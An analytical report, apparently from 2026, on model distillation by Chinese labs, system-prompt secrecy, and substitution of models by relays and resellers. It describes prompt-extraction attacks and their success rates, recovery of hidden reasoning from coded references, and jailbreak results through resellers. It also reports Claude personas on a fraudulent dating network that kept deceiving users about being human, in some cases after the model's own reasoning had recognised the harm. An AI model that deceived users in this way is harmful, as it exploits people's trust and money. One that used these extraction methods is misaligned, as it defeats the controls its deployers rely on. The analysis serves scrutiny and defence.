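On 8 September 2026, two days before Anthropic published its latest findings, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI said in a joint warning that six companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. In the warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (listed as Z.AI, its international name). They called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development.

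The advisory's timeline is hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the models they list include Claude 3.7 (released in February 2025), GPT-5 (August 2025) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025). DeepSeek had released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, so these three models could only have contributed to later updates.

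The agencies also say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, had made a similar accusation in July, according to *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026). Yet Anthropic says that only one distillation case involved its Fable or Mythos models, and it mentions Fable in connection with Zhipu, not Moonshot. The agencies may have evidence that Anthropic lacks or chose not to publish, but they have not explained the difference.

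They add that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies present this as an inference and offer no direct evidence that the state directed the companies.

### What the defences cost honest users

The reasoning a model writes before its final answer is especially useful for distillation because it shows a student model how to reach an answer. OpenAI hid the full reasoning of its o1 model in September 2024, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Anthropic now gives users a summary of Claude's reasoning and encrypts the full text.

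Showing users a summary instead of the model's full reasoning makes the service less transparent. If a contract assistant misreads a termination clause, the full reasoning might show that it relied on a repealed statute or overlooked an amendment, and the summary might leave that out. Outside researchers also lose evidence about the model, such as whether it recognises that they are testing it. Even the full reasoning is an incomplete record, because it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer. But only the developer can read it, so everyone else has to trust the developer's summary.

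Another defence stops a model from reusing its earlier reasoning after a developer changes the earlier parts of a conversation. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 can reuse that reasoning only if the system prompt, the list of tools and all previous messages are unchanged. By default, this check applies to accounts created since 31 August 2026. If something has changed, the developer can choose whether the API rejects the request or drops the reasoning.

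Many ordinary programs make such changes. An assistant might put the current date in its system prompt, shorten old search results to save money, or add a tool halfway through a conversation. Developers who build their requests with Anthropic's own tools don't have to change anything, but those who wrote their own do. A developer with an older account may not see an error that customers with newer accounts see.

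Anthropic also uses classifiers to look for distillation in its traffic. Typical signs are huge numbers of similar prompts about one narrow skill, sent from many coordinated accounts. Some honest customers send similar traffic. A company testing a model before buying it may send thousands of nearly identical questions, and researchers who trace a model's parent from its answers also do this.

Even an accurate classifier can flag mostly honest users when distillers are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 heavy users are distilling, and a classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag 95 distillers and 999 honest users, so about 91% of its flags would be wrong. Anthropic tries to link suspicious accounts to a particular organisation before acting, which should reduce such errors, but it has not published its error rates.

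Anthropic can require users to prove their identity when it sees signs of abuse, such as resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans users who don't comply. This burdens people who lack suitable documents or have good reason to stay anonymous. It also doesn't stop a distiller from using a verified customer's stolen login, and Anthropic says resellers often use stolen credentials.

More drastically, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly changing the answers that suspected distillers receive. According to SecureWorld, the changes could include shallower reasoning or a different style, and the company would not tell the account holder. It would tell safety researchers and outside evaluators, if it could recognise them. *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) describes the targets as high-confidence cases, but the advisory's own summary refers to suspected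 attempts, which could include many more customers.

The secrecy is useful because a distiller who knew about the change could switch accounts. But an honest customer flagged by mistake would pay for one model and get a worse version of it, which is a form of model substitution. If that customer were running a safety test, they would be testing the altered answers instead of the model other people use. Blocking the request would at least let the customer know that something was wrong.

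### Dangerous abilities without the safeguards

Anthropic's main safety argument is that distillation spreads a model's dangerous abilities without its protections. The claim about protections is largely right, though a little overstated. Classifiers that screen Claude's traffic are separate from its weights, so they can't pass to a student model. Refusals can pass if the saved answers contain them, as R1's censorship passed to models distilled from it. But someone collecting answers about programming will save few refusals, and fine-tuning on harmless answers can weaken the student's existing refusals.

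In February, Anthropic said that distilled models were "unlikely to retain" its safeguards, and in September it said that the safeguards "do not transfer". It published no measurements with either statement. The developer of a distilled model can add its own safety training, so if the model readily helps with cyberattacks, that is partly because the developer didn't do enough to prevent it. DeepSeek's models resist jailbreaks poorly, which fits Anthropic's argument but doesn't show that distillation was the cause.

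There is less public evidence on dangerous abilities. Anthropic says its research found that distillation from a leading model can help a student acquire biological or cyber abilities even when the saved exchanges contain little about those subjects. This could be true, because better general reasoning helps with many tasks. However, Anthropic has not said which models it used, how it tested them or how large the effect was. A convincing test would train one copy of a base model on a leading model's answers and a second copy on an equal amount of other good data, then compare their dangerous abilities. Without the second copy, researchers could not tell whether an improvement came from the teacher or from the extra training.

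Anthropic's account of Zhipu suggests that a teacher's safeguards can still limit what a student learns. Anthropic says Zhipu first tried to collect cybersecurity answers from Fable, but gave up because Fable's safeguards interfered. Zhipu's staff then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, which they thought had weaker safeguards. They apparently considered cybersecurity answers worth the extra effort, so general reasoning alone may not have been enough. The episode also shows that one developer's safeguards achieve less when a competitor's model is easier to use.

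### Disputed legitimacy

The accused companies have said little about the latest findings. *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026) reports that Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg and that DeepSeek did not answer questions sent outside office hours. Alibaba had not responded to the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* when it published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) in June.

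The Chinese government has replied more fully. In July it rejected the accusation against Moonshot and said China's AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). After the agencies' advisory, China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a ministry spokesperson called distillation a common, neutral technique, said American companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

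Anthropic agrees that distillation is common. Jacob Klein, its head of threat research, told Bloomberg that the company uses it to improve its own models, as 林 reports. The disagreement is therefore mainly about permission. DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows people to distil it, so an American company that distils R1 has DeepSeek's consent. The ministry doesn't address the alleged use of false identities and stolen payment cards in its reply, and that would be wrong whatever the accounts were for.

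A developer's legal position is weaker where there was no fraud. Copyright may not protect a model's answers, because US law requires a human author. The developer can instead rely on its terms of service, but these bind only people who agreed to them. A company that buys saved conversations from a data vendor, as Anthropic says SenseTime did, may never have agreed to the developer's terms. It is also awkward for AI developers to complain about unauthorised copying, since they trained their own models on books and web pages without asking most authors.

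The accusers have commercial interests too. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, told Chen and Zhang that the allegations were an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and hold back Chinese competitors. Tian's connection to the industry is a reason to treat his claim with caution, especially as Anthropic has since accused SenseTime as well. But Anthropic would benefit if governments restricted its rivals. It also supports limits on selling advanced chips to China, and argues that Chinese companies' progress doesn't show those limits have failed, because much of that progress came from American models.

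Judging that argument requires an estimate of how much worse the Chinese models would be without answers from American models. Neither Anthropic nor the agencies have published one. Kratsios has argued that abilities gained by distillation may not last as American companies get better at preventing it, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If he is right, Chinese models should fall further behind as the defences improve, though other factors, such as a shortage of chips, could have the same effect.

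## Secret system prompts and what a model may say about itself

In many products, the system prompt is at most a few pages of ordinary text, so it is much easier to copy than the model's weights or abilities. Many deployers still try to keep it secret. Users can ask the model about its system prompt, unlike its weights, so the model needs some rule for what to tell them.

### What a system prompt can change

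Much of an assistant's character can come from its prompt. In January 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list the change as a "Personality System Prompt Update". A deployer can also use the prompt to change the model's name and the subjects it discusses, and to make it refuse requests it would otherwise accept.

The prompt can serve the deployer's interests too. The legal-software company could tell its contract assistant to recommend the company's own e-signature service whenever a user mentions signing. The lawyer couldn't tell whether the recommendation came from the model's general knowledge or from a sales instruction. Political slant is just as easy to add. In Ko's experiment, a four-sentence prompt moved a Qwen model almost all the way to Taipei's position on Taiwan.

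Developers try to limit what a prompt can do. OpenAI, for example, trains its models to rank instructions by their source. Since September 2025 the order has been root, system, developer, user and guideline, and nobody is supposed to be able to override the root rules in a conversation. But a deployer can change a great deal without breaking those rules, so the results of a safety test under one prompt may not hold under another.

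### Why deployers keep prompts secret

One reason for secrecy is commercial. The legal-software company may have spent months finding instructions that make a general model review contracts well. A competitor can rent the same model, so with a copy of the prompt it could offer a similar product within days. The risk is greatest for companies whose product is little more than a prompt, and smaller for a company that also has its own library of statutes and past contracts.

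Deployers also want to protect their filters. If a system prompt lists forbidden subjects and the signs the model should use to recognise them, an attacker who reads it can more easily write requests that avoid those signs. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, adds that detailed rules against revealing dangerous information can contain some of that information.

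A third reason is to keep a persona consistent, since a persona is less convincing if the model recites the instructions behind it. OpenAI compares the model to a customer-service agent who uses a training manual to answer questions but doesn't hand it to customers.

Some instructions are secret because customers would dislike them. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop tells its assistant that it can't give refunds and should use empathetic language when refusing. The assistant may tell customers about the refund rule but not about the empathy instruction. Keeping the empathy instruction secret seems harmless, but the same secrecy would cover an instruction to talk customers out of refunds they are legally entitled to.

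### How often people recover prompts

The system prompt is part of the text that a model receives with each request, and the model can repeat any part of that text. Training can make the model less likely to repeat the prompt, but the prompt remains in the text it receives.

In 2023, Jiahao Yu and colleagues tried to extract the prompts of more than 200 custom versions of ChatGPT made by members of the public, and succeeded with 97.2% of them. Many of the makers had probably taken few precautions, so the result may not generalize well to products from large companies. But persistence also works on better-defended models. Divyansh Agarwal and colleagues tested ten models in 2024 and found that a first attempt succeeded 17.7% of the time on average. A second message that exploited the models' tendency to give in to users raised the rate to 86.2%.

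An attacker may be able to recover a hidden prompt without getting the model to repeat it. In 2023, John Morris and colleagues trained a program to reconstruct hidden prompts from a model's next-token probabilities. For Llama 2 7B, the program recovered 27% of prompts word for word. Later work reconstructed prompts from a model's ordinary answers to ordinary questions, which a deployer can hardly refuse to give.

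Models sometimes invent a plausible system prompt, so an attacker has to check that the extracted text is real. Yiming Zhang, Nicholas Carlini and Daphne Ippolito did this by extracting a prompt in several ways and comparing the results. Invented prompts tend to differ between attempts, while copies of a real one agree.

These studies are two or three years old, and developers have since trained their models to protect prompts better. However, an attacker needs only one success, so small chances add up, as they do with attempts to steal weights. If each of 200 independent attempts had a 2% chance of working, the chance of at least one success would be about 98%.

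An attacker who extracts a system prompt can post it online. The UCSF guide *OpenAI Policies & Instructions* separates the documents OpenAI has published from what it describes as a long list of instructions that outsiders have observed or that may have leaked.

### Why a prompt should not hold secrets

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used security guidance, included prompt leakage in its 2025 list of the ten main risks for applications that use language models. It advises that a system prompt "should not be considered a secret" or used as a security control. Passwords, access keys and details of internal systems therefore don't belong in it.

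OWASP gives the example of a bank chatbot whose prompt states a daily transaction limit of $5,000 and a total loan limit of $10,000. If the bank relies on the model to apply these limits, an attacker who learns them can try to persuade the model to make an exception. If the bank's payment software checks every transaction itself, the attacker gains almost nothing from reading the prompt or fooling the model.

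Suppose a contract assistant can search documents from many law firms, and its system prompt tells it to show each user only their own firm's files. A user who got the model to ignore that instruction could read another firm's contracts. A safer design would check the user's login before the search, so the model never receives the other firms' files. Safety filters also work better as separate programs, because an attacker who has manipulated the main model still has to get past them.

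A deployer who follows this advice has less reason to keep the prompt secret. What remains is mostly its commercial value and the persona.

### Published prompts and the Grok incident

The main argument for publishing prompts is that users need them to interpret an assistant's answers. The lawyer would give less weight to a recommendation of the company's e-signature service after reading the instruction behind it. Researchers could also tell whether a change in behaviour came from a new prompt or a new model. Determined people can often recover a prompt anyway, so secrecy mainly keeps it from users who don't try.

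Since August 2024, Anthropic has published the main system prompts for its Claude website and phone apps, with dated versions for each model. The Claude 4 prompt, for example, included the winner of the 2024 US presidential election and an instruction not to begin answers by praising the question.

Elon Musk's company xAI started publishing the system prompts of its chatbot, Grok, after a scandal. On 14 May 2025, Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people on the social network X asked it about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI said the next day that someone, whom it did not name, had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor the bot's answers at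 all hours.

The May episode was the second of its kind in three months. In February, users got Grok to reveal an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the instruction, which the public had learned about only because the prompt was easy to extract. People noticed the May instruction because it worked so clumsily. A subtler one, such as a slight preference for some sources over others, might have lasted much longer.

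In July 2025, two months after xAI published Grok's system prompt, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. Because the prompt was public, readers could see that xAI had recently told the bot not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. xAI deleted that line but later attributed the posts to outdated code that had added a set of old instructions for 16 hours. The published prompt therefore did not include all the instructions the model had received.

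Other published prompts have similar gaps. Anthropic's published prompts cover its own apps but not the products other companies build on Claude. Willison pointed out in May 2025 that they also left out the instructions for tools such as web search, which can be longer than the main prompt. The published prompts also omit a user's saved preferences, notes from earlier conversations and any text Anthropic's software inserts partway through a conversation.

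Even a complete system prompt would not explain behavior that a model learned in training. In July 2025, Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's posts before giving its opinion on a controversial subject, although nothing in its prompt told it to. Outsiders also cannot fully verify a prompt that a company publishes. They can compare it with what they extract from the model, but a match would not show that every user gets the same version.

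### Withholding and lying

Anthropic published Claude's constitution in January 2026 and uses it in training. Both the constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec let a model keep a prompt private, but they differ on how far the model may go to do so.

| Question | Claude's constitution, January 2026 | OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| May the model withhold its prompt? | Yes | Yes, this is the default |
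| May it deny having one? | No, since that would be a lie | It should neither confirm nor deny confidential instructions, and may lie only as a last resort |
| May it withhold which model underlies a branded persona? | Yes | It can usually share the model family, but a developer can mark information as private |
| May it deny being that model? | No | The general rule against lying applies |

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the Spec that reorganises the rules around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.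 The 2025 rules on prompts are therefore probably still a good guide to OpenAI's approach, though some details may have changed.

Anthropic's standard is that Claude "should basically never lie or actively deceive anyone it interacts with". A deployer can give Claude another name and personality, but Claude should not "actively deny being Claude" or imply that it is a different model. Suppose the legal-software company calls its assistant Clara, and the lawyer asks whether Clara runs on Claude. The assistant may reply that it can't discuss this, but not that the software company trained it from scratch. It also shouldn't answer "I'm Clara, and I was made for this company's customers" to make the lawyer think the answer is no, because the constitution rules out creating false impressions with true statements.

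A lawyer who gets a refusal knows that something is missing and can ask the company or decide not to paste in the contract, but a false answer gives them no reason to do either. One objection is that a persona is already slightly misleading, since some users will assume that Clara is the company's own model. The usual defence, that most people know companies put their brands on other firms' technology, is reasonable for the name but wouldn't excuse a false answer to someone who asks.

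In a harder case that OpenAI considers, a system prompt tells the model never to use the word "delve", and a user asks whether its instructions contain that word. Answering "yes" would reveal the prompt and answering "no" would be a lie, so the model should say that it can't help.

Refusing to answer keeps a word in the system prompt secret only if the model also refuses when the word is absent. Suppose it always refuses when the word is in its prompt, but only 10% of the time when the word is absent. A refusal is then ten times as likely if the word is there, which gives the user strong evidence that it is. To reveal nothing, the model would have to refuse equally often in both cases, which means refusing many questions when it has nothing to hide.

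A user can turn even a consistent refusal into an answer. They might ask the model to say "I can't help with that" if its prompt mentions no competitors, and "hello" if it does. If the prompt does mention competitors, every reply either reveals that or, like the usual refusal, is false under the user's terms. OpenAI permits a lie in this kind of case, but only when it is strictly necessary to protect information that higher-ranking instructions have marked as confidential. One could argue that the refusal doesn't really deceive anyone, because a user can't make a stock refusal into a sincere statement just by announcing a code. Still, permission to lie to protect a secret is a bigger concession than permission to stay silent, and users can't see when the model is using it.

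OpenAI also says that a model should not silently follow hidden instructions in a way that misleads the user. If a developer has told it to use only metric units and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles, it should mention that it can't answer in miles before giving the distance in kilometres. But OpenAI makes an exception for instructions that the developer has explicitly marked as confidential, and a company with something to hide is especially likely to mark its instructions that way.

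The two companies differ most clearly over human personas. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should "never deny being an AI if it is asked directly and sincerely", even if the deployer wants it to. The 2025 Model Spec treated honesty towards users as a default that developers could partly override. For example, a developer could give the model a human persona for a legitimate purpose, provided this didn't deceive users in harmful ways. Anthropic's rule is easier for users to rely on because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of what is legitimate or harmful.

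Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but a model may behave differently. In its October 2025 release notes, OpenAI promises that ChatGPT will tell users which model is active when they ask, but the tests described later show why a model's account of its own identity is weak evidence.

### The dating-app network

A case in Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report shows how a deployer can get around such rules. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as having only human members. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 Claude personas on the apps. These personas had talked with at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages.

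That averages at most 94 messages per person and about 36 a day per persona. An enthusiastic human dater might send roughly that many a day, so no single profile's activity would have looked inhuman.

About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people. The studio paid them to do what Claude couldn't, such as making live video calls and following users on social media, so a suspicious user who asked for proof could get it. Even these workers often chose from replies written by another company's model. Messages and matches used up a quota, which users could refill with coins bought in the app.

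The studio's system prompt instructed each persona never to reveal that it was automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to lead the user through a fixed series of stages in the conversation. Other software faked likes and profile visits, and kept a record of users who seemed to doubt that their match was human.

The prompt looked to Claude like one for an ordinary role-play or companion app. Many people knowingly talk to AI characters and don't want them to break the illusion, so a legitimate service might also tell its characters to stay in role. This service was a fraud because of its advertising, its payments and its mixture of real and artificial profiles, none of which appeared in the conversation. The user saw plausible messages that seemed to come from a person, and neither the user nor Claude could have discovered the scheme from one exchange.

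This explains much of what went wrong, but perhaps not all of it. The rule in Claude's constitution requires Claude to recognise when someone sincerely wants to know whether they are talking to a machine, not to understand the deployer's business. That is difficult in role-play, where "are you real?" may be part of the story. Anthropic reports that Claude stayed in persona in effectively all the exchanges it sampled, but it doesn't report how many users asked the question or what answers they got. There were at least 25,000 users, some of whom the studio had marked as suspicious, so it seems likely that some asked and that Claude misled them.

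In a small number of the sampled exchanges, Claude's reasoning identified the harm, and Claude continued to play the character anyway, so a lack of information doesn't explain these cases. Some of these users had told the persona about a serious illness or acute distress. A model could be trained to step out of character whenever a user might sincerely be asking whether they are talking to an AI, or seems to be in danger. Users of honest companion apps would sometimes find this annoying, but that harm would be much smaller than the harm of letting someone confide in and pay for a person who doesn't exist.

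Requiring this studio to publish its system prompts, or to tell users that they were talking to AI, would probably not have been enough to stop it. Its apps contained a component that activated only while Apple's and Google's reviewers were checking them, and the studio could hide its outside payment pages during review. A company willing to deceive reviewers this way could also publish a system prompt other than the one it uses. Anthropic was better placed than any user to detect the scheme because it could compare thousands of conversations across many accounts. It banned the accounts and shared its findings with Apple, Google and the other AI companies whose models the studio had used.

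## Which model answers, and who receives the user's data

The people on the studio's dating apps didn't know they were talking to AI. Customers who do know may still be wrong about which model is answering them. Sometimes getting a different model is harmless or even helps them, but it can also mean that their text goes to a company they never chose to deal with.

### How the claimed and served models come apart

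| What happens | Who usually gains | What may no longer apply |
|---|---|---|
| Whole substitution: a different model answers | The seller, if the other model is cheaper or its answers are useful for training | Every safety test of the claimed model, and possibly the promises about data |
| Reduced precision | The host, which needs less memory per copy | Tests of the full-precision version |
| Silent version change | The developer, which has fewer versions to maintain | Tests of the earlier snapshot |
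| Cost-based routing | The deployer or relay, and the user if it passes on the savings | Tests of the best model in the set, and one host's data terms |
| Safety-based routing | The public, users in distress and the developer | Published results for the model the user chose |
| Handover in mid-conversation | Whoever ordered the switch | Tests in which one model handled the whole conversation |

Reduced precision and silent version changes are easy to miss because the model's name stays the same and most answers barely change. The lawyer's firm might approve its contract assistant after testing it in March, and the developer might move the alias to a new snapshot in April. The new version could be better on average and still misread a type of clause that the old one handled correctly.

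Cost-based routing can be reasonable if the customer knows about it. In July 2026 Cursor introduced a router that picks a model for each programming request. Cursor published general rules for how the router chooses but didn't name the model for each type of task. Suppose a similar router sends 80% of contract questions to a small model that gets 6% of them wrong, and the rest to a large one that gets 2% wrong. The overall error rate is 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 2% = 5.2%. A customer who had seen only the large model's results would expect an error rate of 2%.

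A handover can accompany any of the other changes. The new model has to continue from text that a different model wrote, including any mistakes. Testing each model in a fresh conversation would not show how well the new model does this.

### Customers' requests relayed to Claude

In its September 2026 misuse report, Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers instead of answers from its own model, Kimi. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests, the vast majority to Claude's Opus models. The requests came through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Each account averaged about 56 requests, or fewer than six a day, so a typical account's volume would not have looked suspicious.

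According to Anthropic, DeepSeek checked incoming requests for text that identified certain coding tools, including OpenCode and Anthropic's own Claude Code, which people can also use with other companies' models. It tagged the users of these tools, selected some of them, and sent their requests to Claude Opus. Anthropic doesn't say how many requests DeepSeek relayed.

A dishonest seller would normally substitute a cheaper model, and Claude is not cheap at its official price. However, relaying requests to Claude could have been worth the expense for the training data. Anthropic says Moonshot saved at least some of the relayed exchanges and that both companies extracted Claude's hidden reasoning. Claude returns a coded reference to its reasoning with each answer. The companies saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full text.

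The relaying could also have made the companies' products look better than their models were. As 林 points out, a user who judges Kimi on an answer that Claude wrote is partly judging Claude. Similarly, a safety researcher who tested Kimi's refusals through an affected service might have recorded Claude's refusals instead, and then wrongly expected the downloadable Kimi weights to behave the same way.

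Some press accounts conflated the relayed requests with Anthropic's much larger distillation totals. *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI Over Anthropic’s Claims* (Dellinger, 2026) treats the totals for Moonshot and DeepSeek as counts of user inputs that the companies sent to Claude, but they cover all the distillation traffic that Anthropic attributed to each company. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) says that all seven companies in Anthropic's report relayed customer requests, but Anthropic describes only Moonshot and DeepSeek serving Claude's answers in place of their own models'. The figure of almost 300,000 could understate Moonshot's relaying, because it covers only ten days. Anthropic also doesn't estimate what share of Kimi's traffic this figure represents, so a typical Kimi user can't tell how likely Claude is to have answered them.

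### Xiaomi's saved conversations

Anthropic says Xiaomi saved users' conversations and coding sessions with its MiMo models, then replayed them through Claude to generate training data. Anthropic found no sign that Xiaomi gave Claude's answers to users, so Xiaomi's claim about which model answered them was apparently true. But the users' text still went to Anthropic, a company they hadn't chosen.

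Xiaomi launched its MiMo-V2-Pro model with a free trial, which it later extended. Most of the replaying began just as the trial was ending, and Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered the trial to collect conversations. The timing is consistent with that suspicion, but free trials are a common way to attract customers, and Xiaomi could have decided afterwards to use the data this way.

Many of the conversations had reached Xiaomi through third-party routing services that are popular in the United States and Europe. They contained names, contact details, company data and other sensitive information from hundreds of users, in at least a dozen languages. Anthropic says it has no indication that the data of people in the United States was exposed. A user of such a service might have known about the router and perhaps about Xiaomi, but would have had little reason to expect their text to reach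 Anthropic through a network of fake accounts. A setting that excludes hosts that train on users' data would have helped only if the company running the router knew what Xiaomi was doing.

### What the relayed requests contained

Users sometimes shared sensitive material. One Kimi user, who Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data on one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally. An engineer building an internal system for a large state-owned company revealed code and working login credentials from several major Chinese companies.

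DeepSeek's relayed requests included the specifications and strategic aims of a Chinese technology company's flagship AI programme. Another user was working with data from an agency of Russia's defence ministry, and the requests exposed valid credentials for a government database. Engineers for a Chinese city's police were building software that used national ID numbers to compare people's movements with police records.

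An ordinary company could lose control of its secrets in the same way as these users. The requests also passed through resellers, and Anthropic says such resellers often save exchanges without users' knowledge. If a company learns of the exposure, it can change any exposed passwords, but it can't make a strategy document secret again.

### How far the evidence goes

Anthropic is the accuser, a competitor of both companies and the recipient of the data. It would benefit if customers lost trust in Kimi or DeepSeek. But only Anthropic and the resellers could see the relayed requests arriving, so its account may be the best evidence available even if it is self-interested. As with its distillation claims, Anthropic has not published the underlying records. These records would be hard to release in full without exposing the users again.

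The accusation is weakest on what customers knew. Anthropic says Moonshot's relaying was silent and that users thought they were using Kimi, but it also admits it doesn't know whether Moonshot notified them. It says DeepSeek's customers were "likely" unaware. Anthropic could read what reached Claude, but that would not show every contract or notice Moonshot gave its customers.

The claim that users saw Claude's answers is probably better supported. Anthropic distinguishes these cases from Xiaomi's, which suggests that it looked for evidence on this point. For example, a user's reply to something Claude had written would be strong evidence that the user had seen it. Anthropic doesn't explain whether it relied on such replies.

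Moonshot and DeepSeek had offered no public explanation by 22 September, according to Stan. Their silence doesn't prove the accusation, and a company under investigation has reasons to say little. But if Moonshot had told its customers about the relaying, it could rebut that part of the accusation by producing the notice.

### The reported Chinese inquiry

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, is investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over the relaying, according to people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. The regulator summoned all seven companies in Anthropic's report, then quickly focused on these two because of the examples in it. According to Stan, officials had questioned staff at both companies but had not decided on a penalty. The regulator polices data transfers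 abroad and can, without going to court, order companies to withdraw products.

The inquiry did not focus on Alibaba, although Anthropic attributes far more distillation to it. This suggests the regulator was more concerned about Chinese users' data reaching an American company than about Chinese companies copying an American model. Dellinger suggests the inquiry may also have been a goodwill gesture before a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, but offers only the timing as evidence.

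Anthropic's report prompted the inquiry, so the inquiry isn't independent confirmation. But the regulator can question staff and may be able to get records that Anthropic has never seen, including what the companies told their customers. If it publishes its findings, they could settle much of what remains uncertain.

### Unofficial resellers

Many people turn to unofficial resellers because they can't buy access from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic where they live, or can't afford it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, call these services shadow APIs. A shadow API sells access to a developer's closed models in places the developer has excluded, uses its own credentials to reach those models, and doesn't document where it sends requests. The definition leaves out OpenRouter, which discloses its routing.

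Zhang and colleagues started with 2,113 papers with published code from two 2024 AI conferences. Of these, 92 used language-model APIs, and 21 of the 92 used at least one shadow API. By searching GitHub for the shadow APIs' web addresses, the researchers eventually found 17 services and 187 papers that used them. Peer-reviewed conferences or journals had accepted 116 of the 187 papers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the services, and four of the 17 have since closed.

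Between September and December 2025, the researchers tested three popular services, requesting eight models from each. They compared the patterns in the answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, or 46%, the closest match was not the claimed model. Three more matched the claimed model less closely than they should have. In tests on services the researchers had set up themselves, the method wrongly flagged 3% of those running the claimed model. Errors at that rate would explain about one of the 11 mismatches.

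Some of the apparent substitutions were downgrades. One service charged 9% more than the official price for GPT-4o-mini, but its answers looked like those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. When Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B directly, it was less than two percentage points behind GPT-4o-mini on difficult science questions, but it scored 3.3% on competition mathematics, compared with GPT-4o-mini's 14.4%. A customer who asked mainly ordinary questions might never have noticed the difference.

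Other failures are harder to interpret. In four of the 11, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the customer had ordered, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. Two services' versions of GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, an open model with 9 billion weights, yet they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on competition mathematics, which such a small model could hardly do. The services may have used another model that the test couldn't identify, or sent only some requests to a substitute. The evidence that something was wrong is therefore stronger than the evidence about which model answered.

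The largest drop in accuracy occurred with a model whose identity seemed correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own API, but only about 37% through each of the three services. On a test of legal reasoning, its accuracy fell by 40 to 43 percentage points. Its answers still fit the pattern expected of Gemini 2.5 Flash, so Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services had switched off or limited its reasoning to save money. A service can therefore run the right weights and still give much less accurate answers.

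Price did not predict accuracy across the 24 cases, although a sample this small could easily miss a moderate relationship. One service charged about seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash and apparently supplied the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash instead.

Jailbreaks drew more harmful answers through resellers than through the official API in some tests, and less harmful answers in others. Zhang and colleagues used four jailbreak methods and had another model score the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 1. With one method, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 through the official API and about 0.67 through the resellers. With another, GPT-5-mini scored 0.02 through the official API and 0.04 through one reseller, which is double but still close to zero. The Gemini gap is more worrying, because someone who tested the model through a reseller would have underestimated how well the jailbreak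 works on the official API. The lower score also doesn't show that the reseller's version was safer, since a model that is bad at medicine and law may also give less useful answers to harmful requests.

The tests covered three of the 17 services over a few months, so the 46% failure rate is weak evidence about resellers in general. The failures don't prove intent either, because a badly configured service can also produce poor answers. But because of the 187 papers, the problem matters even to people who never use a reseller. A published safety result for GPT-5 could describe some other model, and readers couldn't tell from the paper.

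### Switching models for safety

A developer may also switch models to protect people. In early September 2025 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Later that month some subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o complained that another model was answering them. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch applied to individual messages and was temporary, and that ChatGPT would say which model was active if the user asked.

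A reasoning model may well handle a crisis better, but the promise to tell users which model is responding if they ask helps only those who suspect a switch. Someone in distress is unlikely to think about model versions, and may notice only that the chatbot they were confiding in has suddenly changed its manner.

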